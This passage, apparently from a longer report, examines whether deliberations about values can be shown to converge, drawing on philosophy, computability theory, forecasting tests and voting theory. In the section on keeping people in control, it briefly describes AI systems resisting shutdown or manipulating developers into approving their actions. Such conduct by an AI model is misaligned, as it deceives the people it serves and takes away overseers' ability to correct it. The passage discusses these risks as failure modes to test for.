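Sobel defends idealizing on the grounds that people can be wrong about what an option is like, even if there is no independent truth about how good it is. A careful test of someone's favorite ice cream might have them rinse their mouth between flavors and vary the order, to get an accurate impression of each. The tester doesn't need to know which flavor the person will prefer, or believe that there is one they ought to like. Sobel argues that a desire based on a false picture of something is, in a sense, not a desire for that thing as it really is. Enoch was not persuaded and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

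Sobel's reason seems good, but it supports only the part of idealization that gives people an accurate picture of their options. It does not support making them kinder, or having them grow up farther together as CEV requires. Sobel also grants that an idealization loses this justification to the extent that it can't provide an accurate forecast, and the first-kiss example suggests that nobody could forecast everything accurately.

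Researchers can still test whether a deliberation meets this more modest goal. Suppose a mini-public endorses permanent night shifts because its members believe that workers get used to them within a week. Researchers can check by asking night workers. If the belief is false, the deliberation failed by Sobel's standard, regardless of what the ideal answer about night shifts is.

### Which improvements count

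The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is sympathetic to the idea that idealized attitudes determine value, but doubts that anything singles out one idealization as the right one. He imagines a version of himself with full information, which needs a brain the size of a galaxy to hold it all. This version wants a world of complicated light patterns bouncing between tiny mirrors, for reasons that depend on concepts the present Carlsmith can't understand. It can only tell him that the appeal is a bit like happiness, and warn him that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. By hypothesis, Carlsmith would agree if he went through the same process, but he can't tell whether the process would show him something precious or turn him into an alien.

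The same question comes up in more ordinary cases. Suppose a novel regularly turns altruists into egoists without containing any falsehoods or logical errors. An altruist who hears about the novel may call its effect brainwashing, but would call it insight after reading the book. One way to tell the difference might be to ask whether the method of persuasion would work for any conclusion, as with an orator who can talk people into anything. But attachment to one's hometown would fail this test, since a person who grew up elsewhere would be attached to a different town. The novel might pass, because it persuades people through its particular arguments.

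Carlsmith considers three possible grounds for choosing an idealization. The first is the facts about the world, but these don't determine how much weight a simple principle should have against a strong intuition about a particular case. The second is the person's present attitudes toward reflection. People are often torn about how to reflect, though, and if their present attitudes settled the question, they could never discover that those attitudes were mistaken. The third is what the person would choose if idealized, which is circular, like using the best voting system to choose the best voting system.

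Requiring people to approve of the process once it is over would not help much, because someone who has been brainwashed into maximizing paperclips will probably be glad it happened. More checking doesn't clearly solve the problem either. A procedure in which ten copies of a person think for a thousand years could have used a hundred copies, or had another group check every step.

All reasonable procedures might lead to the same place. Carlsmith regards this as an empirical question and guesses that the result would depend a fair amount on where people start. One could instead tolerate some vagueness. Hardly any plausible idealized version of a person would devote their life to eating bricks, so doing so would be a mistake even if those versions disagreed about much else.

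A proxy can still play a limited role. Suppose someone's idealized selves would give between 10 and 40 percent of their income to charity, depending on the path their reflection took. A deliberation that moves the person from 0 to 5 percent brings them closer to all of these selves. One that moves them from 15 to 30 percent brings them closer to some and further from others, so there is no overall answer about whether it helped.

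Some people argue that we can safely act as if reflection has a single endpoint, because if it doesn't, all the outcomes are equally good and nobody loses anything. One of Carlsmith's readers objected that this holds only for people without firm convictions, since an altruist who defers to a process that makes them an egoist has given up something they thought worth fighting for. Carlsmith would treat idealized selves as advisors he is free to ignore, and he thinks people partly create their values by choosing.

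### A truth to find, or a disagreement to live with

Moral realists have a reason to expect reflection to converge, because they believe some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. *Against Coercion* (2026) compares objective moral values to mathematics, where a human, an AI and an extraterrestrial would all get the same result from a correct proof. If such values exist, an AI that is a genuine moral agent has a decent chance of discovering and adopting them, whether or not its designers want it to.

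Moral realism does not guarantee convergence, because even ideal reflection might miss some moral truths. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) notes that universal moral truths could exist even if humans and AI agreed on very little, since either could be badly mistaken. If they did agree, it might be because both are capable of moral reflection.

If two deliberations about the same question reach different answers, a realist can take this as evidence that at least one went wrong, but it doesn't show which. Agreement is some evidence that both are right, but much weaker evidence if the participants in both learned their ethics from the same books, as people and language models largely have.

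In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing... quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) reject what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the assumption that rational people with enough time, information and freedom from bias would eventually agree on a single ethics. They compare it to geometry's axiom about parallel lines, which mathematicians can replace to get a different but equally consistent geometry. They think the convergence axiom is also optional, and that it fits human societies poorly because some disagreements persist despite education, information and time to think. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* makes a related criticism of the idea that a society has some hidden objective which everyone's better self would endorse. That idea treats all disagreement as ultimately misunderstanding. The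 paper argues instead that people have real conflicts that no argument will remove, and that they live together because they have ways of managing those conflicts.

Lasting disagreement is a good reason not to expect consensus from any deliberation people could run. It is weaker evidence about ideal reflection, because nobody has had unlimited time and information. Leibo and colleagues would rather study convergence empirically than assume it, but the most anyone could observe directly is stability.

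Their own approach fails more visibly, when courts, legislatures and habits of compromise stop containing conflict. But the absence of conflict is not enough to show that an arrangement is good. They count coercion among the things that can keep a society stable, so one held together by fear might look like a success.

### Procedures that make their own answers right

Proceduralists would say that critics are wrong to look for a target beyond the deliberation. John Rawls contrasted a criminal trial with a series of fair bets. A trial is supposed to convict the guilty, and it can fail at this even if everyone follows the rules. Gambling has no such independent standard. If the bets are fair and nobody cheats, any resulting distribution of winnings and losses is fair. Rawls called the gambling case pure procedural justice. If deliberation about values works the same way, its outcome is the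 ideal, not an approximation of it.

On this view, a procedure has gone wrong if someone broke its rules, for example by excluding a group, withholding information or miscounting the votes. Auditors can look for all of these. But if nobody broke the rules, the fact that the outcome horrifies people afterward is not evidence against it.

Fairness alone also doesn't explain why anyone should deliberate. The organizers could draw one participant's opinion from a hat, which would give everyone an equal chance. People who think discussion is better usually believe that it improves the answer, so they need some standard of improvement. They can't simply appeal to the wisdom of crowds because, as Steingrüber and Baum note, mathematical arguments that large groups of voters are accurate assume that there is a fact for them to be accurate about.

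Rawls added that a fair procedure makes its outcome fair only if people actually carry it out. A casino can't take someone's money on the grounds that they could have lost it in a fair game. This is a problem for Leike's simulated mini-publics, and for any AI that acts on a prediction of what people would decide. Even if the prediction is perfect, the outcome might not be fair, because nobody carried out the procedure.

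Jürgen Habermas gave discussion a larger role. Roughly, he held that a norm is valid if everyone it affects could accept it in a discussion that is open to all and free of coercion, where only the better argument counts. No real meeting fully satisfies these conditions, so even a record of who spoke and who was interrupted wouldn't show what the ideal discussion would have concluded.

Researchers may be able to learn something about why people changed their minds. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026), a paper on how AI systems should handle disagreement, proposes that any revision of a view should track "reasons rather than power." Suppose that most of a panel changes its mind after a professor makes an argument. Researchers could have a student make the same argument, word for word, to a similar panel. If far fewer people change their minds, the professor's status probably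 accounted for much of the original change. Deferring to a professor's expertise could be reasonable on a factual question, but it is harder to defend on a question of values.

### Keeping people in control while they reflect

Christiano avoids the need for a target in another way, which he defended in an exchange with Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI alignment. They discussed a form of amplification in which an AI deliberates by combining many short pieces of human thinking. Dai saw two ways to justify trusting it. Researchers might work out what good reasoning is and prove that the system does it, or they might show that its answers are close enough to those of a group of people deliberating in ideally safe and supportive conditions. He doubted that anyone could do either in time. An argument often changes people in ways they can't put into words, and a system that keeps only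 what they write down every ten minutes would lose those changes.

Christiano replied that an AI has to be competent and help people stay in control while they reflect however they prefer, but it does not need to share the values they would reach. He also thought Dai's standard was too demanding, because people happily use a toaster or a textbook without proving that it will leave their later reasoning intact. Dai answered that people have plenty of experience with toasters and textbooks. He added that usually nobody can exploit a subtle error in a textbook, but that this might not be true in a world with several superintelligent AIs.

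By Christiano's standard, the AI fails if it deceives people or prevents them from changing course. Testers can look for some of these failures, for example by checking whether the AI resists being shut down. Subtle influence is harder to judge. Christiano acknowledged that it is difficult to define the "bad" optimization an AI should avoid, though he thought this looked easier than proving that the AI's reasoning is correct. The AI still meets his standard if people remain in control but talk themselves into something monstrous.

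*Legitimate Deliberation* tries to say more about which influences are bad. It starts with endorsement. Alice endorses Bob's opinion about a claim X if she would adopt his probability on learning it:

P_Alice(X | P_Bob(X) = p) = p.

People should not endorse all of their own future opinions, because they forget things, such as what they had for lunch, and are sometimes drunk. An AI that endorsed all of its developers' future opinions would be obedient in one respect, since it would shut down on Tuesday if it could predict that they would decide on Wednesday that it should have. But it might also manipulate them into approving of whatever it did, because it would trust their approval no matter how it had obtained it. The essay therefore argues that AI systems should trust future opinions only when people and AI systems arrive at them legitimately, meaning through reasoning that deserves endorsement.

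The essay lists dozens of possible signs of legitimacy, including that nobody aimed the reasoning at a particular conclusion, that the relevant people had a chance to object, and that no similarly legitimate argument supports the opposite conclusion. The last sign implies that if two groups reach opposite conclusions through equally good reasoning, neither conclusion is secure, even if both groups followed every rule, but a proceduralist could disagree.

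People will still disagree about which signs matter most. One commenter thinks the best they can do is use their existing notions of legitimacy to resolve conflicts within those notions, which is close to the circularity that worries Carlsmith. Mistakes in the list could also be harmful because, according to the essay, a system that rules out many ways of manipulating people but misses a few could easily be catastrophic.

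## Whether convergence can be detected without knowing the ideal answer

Even if ideal reflection on a question has a single endpoint, the people running a deliberation have only the deliberation's answers to judge whether they have reached it or are getting closer. Since the 1960s, mathematicians have studied a simpler version of this problem, in which a machine is certain to reach the right answer but does not indicate when it has.

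### Answers that become final without a signal

An ordinary algorithm gives its answer and stops. *Limiting recursion* (Gold, 1965) considers algorithms that produce an endless sequence of guesses. Such an algorithm solves a problem "in the limit" if all its guesses after some finite point are correct and the same. *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski* (Putnam, 1965) describes a machine that may revise its answer any finite number of times. Its latest answer is correct unless the machine is going to revise it again, and there is no procedure for telling whether it will.

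A function f is *computable in the limit* if a computable function g(x, n) gives a guess at f(x) at each stage n, and the guesses are eventually always correct. That is, for every x there is a stage N such that g(x, n) = f(x) for all n ≥ N. The definition guarantees that N exists but gives no way to compute it.

The standard example is whether a computer program will ever stop. An observer can run the program one step at a time, guessing "it never stops" while it keeps running and switching permanently to "it stops" if it does. The observer's guess is eventually right for every program and changes at most once. For example, a program might compute n² + n + 41 for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and stop at the first result that isn't prime. The first forty results, from 41 to 1,601, are all prime, but the next is 1,681, which is 41 × 41. The program therefore stops after forty results in a row have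 supported the guess that it never will.

No general formula gives the time an observer must wait for the final guess. If there were a computable bound B(p) on the stage at which the guess about program p becomes final, anyone could run p for B(p) steps and learn from the guess at that point whether p ever stops. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can determine this for every program. Putnam also considered machines with a known limit on how often they change their answer, but knowing the limit helps only once the machine has used up its changes. In the stopping example the limit is one, so "it stops" is final as soon as it appears, but "it never stops" remains provisional however long the observer waits.

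In *Convergence to the Truth*, the philosopher Hanti Lin uses ravens to explain the difference. Someone who wonders whether all ravens are black can answer yes until a raven of another color turns up. This method converges to the truth if any such raven would turn up sooner or later. But the amount of evidence it needs depends on which world the observer is in, and no fixed number of black ravens is enough in every world. In a deliberation, the corresponding assumption is that the participants will eventually raise every good objection, which could be false if they all have the same blind spot.

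Rudolf Carnap complained that guarantees about the long run are no help in the short run, since a method can give absurd answers for its first thousand observations and still converge. Lin replies by also requiring that a method never abandon the right answer once it has reached it. In the raven case, this rules out concluding from a series of black ravens that some raven must be another color. The requirement gives people a reason to prefer some methods to others, but it does not give them a way to know when to stop.

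### Verdicts that no argument will overturn

In *Defeasible Reasoning*, Pollock describes a similar problem for anyone who reasons by weighing arguments. He calls a conclusion justified if it survives all the arguments a reasoner has constructed so far, and warranted if it would survive all the arguments they could construct from the same information. Warrant is "justification in the limit". A reasoner who waited to be sure that a conclusion was warranted might wait forever, because a warranted conclusion must at least be logically consistent, and no mechanical procedure can confirm consistency in every case where it holds. People therefore have to act on conclusions that they may later retract, as a mini-public does when it votes at the end of a weekend.

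The claim that no argument will ever overturn a verdict loosely resembles the claim that a program will never stop. One successful objection would refute the claim about the verdict, but no number of failed objections would prove it. Not all the differences between the two cases make the deliberators' position worse.

The guess about whether a program stops can change only once, but a verdict could go back and forth indefinitely, because new arguments can reinstate earlier conclusions. In Pollock's example, someone who has seen many white swans concludes that all swans are white. An ornithologist says otherwise, which defeats the conclusion, and then a reliable friend says that the ornithologist is incompetent, which restores it.

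*On the Complexity of the Grounded Semantics for Infinite Argumentation Frameworks* (Andrews and San Mauro, 2025) examines how hard it is to determine which arguments survive when some attack others. A very skeptical reasoner accepts every argument that nothing attacks, discards whatever those arguments attack, and repeats. With n arguments, this takes at most n rounds. With infinitely many, even an infinite sequence of rounds may not be enough, and the problem can be so much harder than the halting problem that no algorithm, even one that can keep revising its answer, is guaranteed to settle on the right one.

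The problem becomes much easier if each argument has only finitely many attackers. *Complexity of Grounded Semantics and Preferred Semantics in Finitary Argumentation Frameworks* (2026) shows that a computer can then eventually confirm any argument that this reasoner should accept, but may search forever on an argument the reasoner should not accept. This reverses the stopping example, because here a search can confirm that a verdict is safe. But the computer needs a complete list of the objections to each argument, which no citizens' assembly has. Without that list, the computer could never tell that an argument had no attackers.

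People may also be unable to follow arguments beyond a certain length. There would then be only finitely many to consider, so checking them all would be computable, but it would take far too long, since a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10²⁰⁰⁰ different sequences of 500 words. Finally, Turing's result rules out a method that works for every program, but we can easily see that some programs will never stop. Likewise, people might have good reason to think that no argument will overturn their verdict against torture, even without a test that works for every verdict.

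### Changes that keep getting smaller

Shrinking changes do not guarantee convergence, as the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … illustrates. If a panel raises its recommended budget for a program by those amounts, in millions of dollars, in successive rounds, the total increase has no upper limit. After 1,000 rounds, the budget has risen by about $7.5 million and the latest change is only $1,000, so an observer might think the budget was nearly final. The total increase passes $10 million after about 12,400 rounds.

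Many answers must stay within a fixed range but can still keep changing forever. Support for a proposal, for instance, must stay between 0 and 100 percent. Suppose that in round n it moves by 1/n of that range, rising until it reaches the top, then falling until it reaches the bottom, then rising again. Each crossing takes about 1.7 times as many rounds as have already passed, so a crossing that starts after 1,000 rounds takes about 1,700 more. Support would never settle, even though an observer would see longer and longer periods in which it barely moved.

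Knowing how fast a panel's changes must shrink would put a limit on how far it is from its endpoint. If every change is at most half the previous one, all future changes together can't exceed the latest change, so a panel that last changed its answer by $1,000 is within $1,000 of its endpoint. A programmer might be able to prove such a rule for a simulated group. But if a real group's changes have halved for ten rounds, that doesn't show they will halve in the eleventh, because someone may raise a new objection.

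### Repeating the deliberation with separate panels

Watching one deliberation can't show that it has finished, so the remaining checks compare it with something else. The simplest is to give the same question to several panels that don't communicate. The machine learning conference NeurIPS did this in 2021 by having two committees decide independently on the same papers. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) cites a correlation of 0.58 between their decisions, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

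Disagreement between panels puts a lower limit on how often they are wrong. If a yes-or-no question has a right answer and two panels disagree about it, exactly one of them is wrong. So if two panels disagree on 30 percent of such questions, their average error rate must be at least 15 percent. If a question has no right answer, disagreement shows only that the outcome depends on which panel decides it.

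Agreement is harder to interpret, because the panels may all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose a question has two possible answers, equally likely beforehand. There is a 20 percent chance that all the panels share a misleading briefing, in which case each panel has only a 10 percent chance of being right. Otherwise, each has a 90 percent chance. Apart from the briefing, the panels err independently. The chance that one panel is right is

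0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.74.

Now suppose that ten panels reach the same verdict. The chance of all ten being right is 0.2 × 0.1¹⁰ + 0.8 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.279. The chance of all ten being wrong is 0.2 × 0.9¹⁰ + 0.8 × 0.1¹⁰, or about 0.070. The probability that a unanimous verdict is right is therefore

0.279 / (0.279 + 0.070) ≈ 0.80.

Nine additional panels have raised the probability that the shared answer is right only from 74 to 80 percent. Most of that gain comes from the second panel, whose agreement brings the probability to 79 percent. Even a hundred unanimous panels would leave it at 80 percent, because their agreement would not show whether the briefing was misleading. Someone who treated the ten panels as independent, each with a 74 percent chance of being right, would estimate the chance that their unanimous answer is wrong at about 1 in 35,000, when it is really 1 in 5. The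 best-known theorem about the accuracy of large juries assumes this kind of independence.

Measuring how often the panels agree wouldn't reveal the problem either. Any two panels agree 82 percent of the time whether the briefing is sound or misleading, even though their verdicts are usually right in the first case and usually wrong in the second.

### Changing the briefing, the participants and the order

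Organizers can learn more by varying whatever the panels have in common. Suppose a different team writes each panel's briefing, and each briefing has its own 20 percent chance of being misleading. If two panels agree, they are now right with probability 0.74² / (0.74² + 0.26²), or about 0.89. So two panels with separate briefings provide better evidence than ten panels that share one. Real briefings are never completely independent, since the teams may rely on the same government report or draft with the same language model.

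If a new briefing changes the verdict, organizers learn that the verdict depends on the briefing, but not which briefing was better. Value questions may have no neutral briefing to use as a baseline. A briefing about a proposed dam could begin with the villages it would flood or with the people downstream it would protect, and be accurate either way.

Changing the participants raises a similar difficulty. If a panel of renters supports rent control and a panel of homeowners opposes it, one of them may have made a mistake, or they may want different things. Asking both panels what rent control would do to rents and construction would help distinguish these cases. If their predictions conflict, at least one panel has the facts wrong. If they expect the same consequences and still disagree, they may have different values, and the check has not found an error.

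Organizers can also vary the order in which panels hear the same material. Zhao, in *Pseudo-Bayesian updating*, proposes that order should make no difference when the pieces of information neither reinforce nor contradict each other. A reply makes little sense before the claim it answers, so organizers should shuffle only material that can stand alone. They also need several panels for each order. In the briefing example, panels that heard everything in the same order would still disagree 18 percent of the time, so disagreement could be attributed to order only if panels that heard different orders disagreed more often than that.

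If panels reached different conclusions after seeing the same material in different orders, that would be direct evidence of path dependence. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence against it, because ten pieces of material can be arranged in more than 3.6 million orders and organizers can try only a few. A panel that had already made up its mind and ignored the material would also be unaffected by the order.

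### Test questions, later endorsement and manipulators

The organizers can also mix in questions whose answers they already know. This is the only check on the list that measures validity directly, though only for the test questions. If a panel answers 20 of them correctly, its error rate on questions of that kind is probably below 14 percent, since a panel with a higher rate would have less than a 5 percent chance of a perfect score. A panel might do well on test questions about the cost of a hospital and still be bad at weighing a few people's lives against many people's convenience. The check can reveal a misleading briefing only if the briefing also misleads participants about the test questions. Participants who recognize the test questions may also take more care over them than over the rest.

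Organizers can ask participants months later whether they still endorse the result. By then they are away from the group and may have heard objections that nobody raised at the time. Widespread regret would suggest that people had yielded to pressure or misunderstood the proposal. But people like to think they decided well, and they may endorse the result of a bad process, as with Carlsmith's brainwashed paperclip maximizer. The figures also depend on who replies. Suppose 60 of 100 participants answer the follow-up survey and 54 of them still agree. That is 90 percent of those who replied, but the number who still agree among the original 100 could be anywhere from 54 to 94.

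A more demanding check is to hire someone to manipulate the deliberation. The organizers toss a coin to decide which verdict the manipulator aims for, so that the strength of the case for one side doesn't bias the result. Suppose 70 percent of panels choose option A when the manipulator aims for A, and 30 percent choose it when the manipulator aims for B. Then the manipulator determined the verdict in at least 40 percent of panels, whichever option is better.

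If the manipulator fails, the organizers learn only that this person could not manipulate the panels with that much time and money. A more capable AI system might succeed. Stubbornness can also look like resistance to manipulation, so organizers should check that the same panels change their minds when someone shows them a real mistake.

### Forecasts of the final verdict

The last check relies on a property of rational forecasts. After each session, the organizers ask every participant for the probability that the panel will endorse a proposal at the end. New arguments should change these forecasts, but participants should not be able to predict in which direction. If Alice says 60 percent today and expects to say 70 percent tomorrow, she already thinks the evidence will justify a higher figure, so she should raise her forecast now. She could reasonably expect an equal chance of saying 40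 or 80 percent tomorrow, because these average to 60.

In symbols, if πₜ is her forecast at time t, then

E[πₜ₊₁ | what she knows at time t] = πₜ.

Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. The condition applies only to predictions made from what Alice knows. Organizers who have read tomorrow's briefing may be able to predict how her forecast will move, even if she is rational.

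It helps to ask Alice how likely she thinks the proposal is to be right, as well as how likely the panel is to endorse it. Suppose she now says there is a 40 percent chance that it is right, but expects to say 70 percent by Sunday. Either she should move to 70 percent now, or she expects the weekend to mislead her. Her forecast of the panel's verdict might not reveal this problem. If she foresees that a charismatic speaker will win everyone over, she can correctly forecast a 95 percent chance of endorsement from the start and never need to revise it.

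Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, derived a more sensitive test from the martingale property. They measure movement by adding up the squares of the changes in a forecast, and measure uncertainty as π(1 − π), which is greatest at 50 percent and zero at 0 or 100 percent. For a rational forecaster,

expected total movement = expected reduction in uncertainty.

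The proof takes one line of algebra for each step. If a forecast moves from π to π′, the movement minus the reduction in uncertainty is

(π′ − π)² − [π(1 − π) − π′(1 − π′)] = (2π − 1)(π − π′).

The first factor is already fixed when the forecast is π, and the second averages to zero because the expected value of π′ is π. The two sides are therefore equal on average at every step, so their totals are also equal on average.

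Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with someone who watches two tosses of a fair coin and forecasts whether both will be heads. The forecast starts at 25 percent, so the initial uncertainty is 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16. If the first toss is heads, the forecast rises to 50 percent and then moves to 100 or 0 percent, for a total movement of 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16. If the first toss is tails, the forecast drops to 0 and stays there, for a total movement of 1/16. The average of 5/16 and 1/16 is 3/16, as the identity requires.

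In a deliberation, too much movement suggests that people overreact to each speaker or forget what they heard earlier. Too little suggests that they underreact, or that they interpret everything in favor of their first impression and become confident without learning much. Forecasts that start at 50 percent and end in certainty should have an average movement of 0.25. Augenblick and Rabin calculate that a rational forecaster's movement would exceed 2.69 less than 5 percent of the time. Seventeen swings between 30 and 70 percent are enough to exceed it. Very little movement in a single forecast does not prove that the forecaster underreacted, because some rational forecasts approach certainty in tiny steps.

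A failed check may reflect the forecaster more than the deliberation. Augenblick and Rabin found that beliefs moved about 20 percent too much among more than 3,000 people forecasting geopolitical events, who were not deliberating about values. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. A weekend of discussion provides a lot of weak evidence, so organizers should expect some excess movement even if the deliberation is sound.

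He et al. turned the martingale property into a test for language models. Their Martingale Score is the slope of a line relating the change in a model's stated belief to its initial belief. The slope should be about zero. A slope of 0.10 means that if one belief starts 30 points higher than another, the gap tends to widen by 3 points with each step of reasoning. When models from 2024 and 2025 reasoned step by step, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, instructions and subject. It averaged 0.037 on forecasting questions and 0.103 on disputed opinions from an online forum. This difference is a reason to doubt that good reasoning on questions with known answers carries over to questions of value.

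On the forecasting questions, higher scores went with less accurate answers. He et al. found no such relationship for predictions of which papers a conference would accept, perhaps because those decisions are themselves noisy. Nobody could test for one on the disputed opinions. A positive slope is also ambiguous, because the model may be entrenching a prejudice, or it may have started out too cautious and become more confident for good reasons.

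Augenblick and Rabin's test also cannot detect drift from a starting forecast of 50 percent, where the factor 2π − 1 is zero. If every participant moved from 50 percent to 75, the drift would be perfectly predictable, but movement and the reduction in uncertainty would both be 0.0625. Organizers can detect this drift by also checking whether the average forecast rises or falls. Neither comparison would detect people who reason correctly from bad evidence. Participants who trusted the misleading briefing could revise their forecasts correctly throughout the weekend and still have only a 10 percent chance of reaching the right verdict.

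## Theorems about groups that argue: agreement, juries and debate

The forecasting checks test whether people revise their beliefs by the rules of probability. Several theorems describe what must happen when a group talks or votes, assuming that its members revise their beliefs this way or that their answers have some other convenient property. Some of these assumptions are much less plausible when the question is what to value.

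### Agreement between people who start with the same beliefs

In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) considered two people who start with the same *prior*, meaning they assign the same probability to every possible state of the world. They then learn different things and update rationally. If their new probabilities for some event are common knowledge, the probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that each person knows both probabilities, knows that the other knows them, knows that the other knows that, and so on. Neither has to know the other's evidence.

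In *We Can't Disagree Forever* (1982), Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that two such people can reach agreement by taking turns announcing their current probabilities. Suppose someone draws a card numbered from 1 to 9, and Alice and Bob want to estimate the probability that it is a 3 or a 4. Alice learns whether the card is 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. Bob learns whether it is 1–4, 5–8 or 9. Each knows what kind of hint the other received. The card is a 1.

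1. Alice says 1/3, because one of her three remaining cards is a 3 or a 4.
2. Bob says 1/2, because two of his four remaining cards are. This tells Alice that the card is not a 5 or a 6.
3. Alice says 1/3 again. If the card were a 4, she would now be certain of it, so Bob rules out the 4.
4. Bob says 1/3.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that for any number n, two perfectly rational people can repeat the same conflicting opinions for n − 1 steps and then agree at step n. Hearing the other person repeat an opinion can be enough to change someone's mind, so opinions that have stayed the same for many steps may still change.

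People can also agree without pooling what they know. Suppose Alice sees the result of one fair coin toss and Bob sees another, and they want to know whether the coins match. Each puts the probability at 50 percent whatever they saw, so they agree at once, although together they know the answer. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis found that such cases are rare. If each coin landed heads 51 percent of the time, Alice would say 51 percent after seeing heads and 49 percent after seeing tails, and Bob could work out what she saw. But this requires people to report exact probabilities. If they rounded to the nearest ten percent, both would say 50 percent whatever they saw.

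*The Complexity of Agreement* (Aaronson 2005) shows that two people can agree within ε with probability at least 1 − δ by exchanging on the order of 1/(δε²) messages, however much they know. The reason is closely related to Augenblick and Rabin's identity. When Alice announces an estimate, Bob's next estimate should equal hers on average, so the expected squared gaps between successive estimates add up to at most the initial uncertainty, which is no more than 0.25. As long as the two remain more than ε apart with probability δ, each message adds at least δε² to that sum. To agree within 10 percentage points with 90 percent probability, they therefore need at most 0.25/(0.1 × 0.1²) = 250 messages.

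Ordinary conversations are very different. In one of Aaronson's examples, Bob thinks there is a 5 percent chance of useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice tells him she thinks the chance is 90 percent. If they met the theorem's conditions, she should expect his estimate to move, on average, all the way to 90 percent.

Agreement does not guarantee that the agreed answer is true. Aaronson remarks that two people who ignored their evidence and both said one half would agree before exchanging any messages. People who share a badly mistaken prior can also reason perfectly and agree on something false. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) lists the conditions under which the agreed estimate is approximately correct as an open question. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) studies people who tell each other which action they think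 is best. The benefit of agreeing in this way can shrink exponentially as the problem requires more communication.

### Agreement between people who start with different beliefs

The common prior is the assumption most at risk. Aaronson defends it by arguing that if two people have different priors, something must have caused the difference, such as their friends, their teachers or ultimately their genes. Someone who would have held the opposite opinion with different genes might then wonder why they should favor the opinion they have. This is a good reason for doubt about a factual question. It is less persuasive about values, since people can know that they would have loved a different hometown if they had grown up there, and still love their own no less.

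Aumann's theorem also requires both people to be estimating the same thing. If Alice and Bob ask whether a dam is worth building, and Alice cares more about the villages it would flood, they are estimating different quantities. Like the panels of renters and homeowners, they could expect the same consequences and still disagree. A moral realist might reply that both are estimating a single moral truth, but then Alice and Bob would also need a common prior about moral truths.

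In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) drops the common prior and considers N agents, some human and some AI, who must agree on M tasks. They exchange messages until their current beliefs could all have come from one prior, then continue as if they had shared it from the start. For two agents and one task, this takes at most on the order of D + 1/(ε²δ²) messages, where D is the number of possible states of the world. D can be large, since thirty yes-or-no facts are enough to produce more than a billion states. Aaronson's bound does not depend on D.

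Nayebi also gives a lower bound on the order of MN² log(1/ε) bits for some tasks, whatever method the agents use. The factor of M is a problem if, as Leike expects, developers need answers to millions of value questions, because the agents have to communicate about each question separately if the questions are unrelated. The factor of N² looks too high, though. The proof adds up the bits that every pair of agents needs, but the agents in its example only have to agree on the sum of their numbers. They could all send rounded numbers to one agent, who would send back the total. This would take only on the order of N log(N/ε) bits per task.

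In Nayebi's model, the agents may start with different beliefs, but they all estimate the same quantity for each task. The result does not cover people who have the same beliefs but want different things.

### Majorities that are almost certainly right or wrong

The Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, concerns voting without discussion. Suppose a yes-or-no question has a correct answer, an odd number n of people vote on it, and each is right with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that the majority is right is

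Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k voters are right. With p = 0.6, the majority is right 65 percent of the time among three voters and about 98 percent of the time among 101. With p = 0.4, a majority of 101 is right only about 2 percent of the time. Adding voters therefore helps only if each is more likely to be right than wrong, and on a value question nobody can check this.

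Shared errors remove most of this benefit, as they did for the panels with a misleading briefing. Even a weak correlation between voters is enough. Suppose the public evidence is sound 70 percent of the time, and each voter is right with probability 0.72 when it is sound and 0.32 when it is misleading. The average voter is still right 60 percent of the time, and the correlation between any two voters is only 0.14, but the majority of 101 voters is right about 70 percent of the time instead of 98 percent.

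Discussion can create this kind of correlation. Suppose 101 people who are each right 60 percent of the time listen to a persuasive speaker who is right 80 percent of the time, and all of them adopt the speaker's view. Each person becomes more accurate, but the majority's accuracy falls from 98 to 80 percent. Organizers who measured only individual accuracy would think the discussion had helped.

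The theorem also requires everyone to have the same correct answer. Suppose the right outcome is whatever most voters would favor after ideal reflection. Of 101 voters, 56 would favor option A and 45 option B, and each has a 0.6 probability of voting that way now. The expected vote for A is 56 × 0.6 + 45 × 0.4 = 51.6, and A wins only about 59 percent of the time. Each voter is as reliable as before, but the expected margin is much smaller, so voters' errors are more likely to change the result.

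### Small groups that compare two options

A vote also leaves out how strongly people feel. *Metric distortion* measures how much this can worsen the result. Researchers represent voters and options as points in space, with each voter preferring closer options. The best option has the smallest total distance to all the voters, but a voting rule uses only each voter's ranking. The rule's distortion is the largest possible ratio of the winner's total distance to the best option's.

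For example, suppose option A is at 0 on a line and option B is at 2. Fifty-one voters are at about 1, slightly closer to A, and 49 are at B. A wins the vote, although the voters' total distance to A is about 51 + 98 = 149 and their total distance to B is only about 51. The ratio is about 2.9, and it approaches 3 as the vote gets closer to a tie. No rule that picks a winner from rankings can guarantee a distortion below 3 without using chance, or below 2.11 with it.

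Goel, Goyal and Munagala (2025), in *Metric Distortion of Small-group Deliberation*, asked whether conversation could beat these limits. In their scheme, many random groups each discuss just two options and choose one. The overall winner is the option that wins the most of these pairwise contests, a method called the Copeland rule. They considered two models of what happens within a group:

| Group size | Group picks the option closer to its members in total | Chance of picking an option depends on how strongly its supporters feel |
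|---|---|---|
| 2 | at most 4.41 | at most 3.35 |
| 3 | at most 2.78 | at most 2.31 |
| 4 | no separate figure | at most 1.91 |
| Voting without discussion | at least 3 | at least 2.11 |

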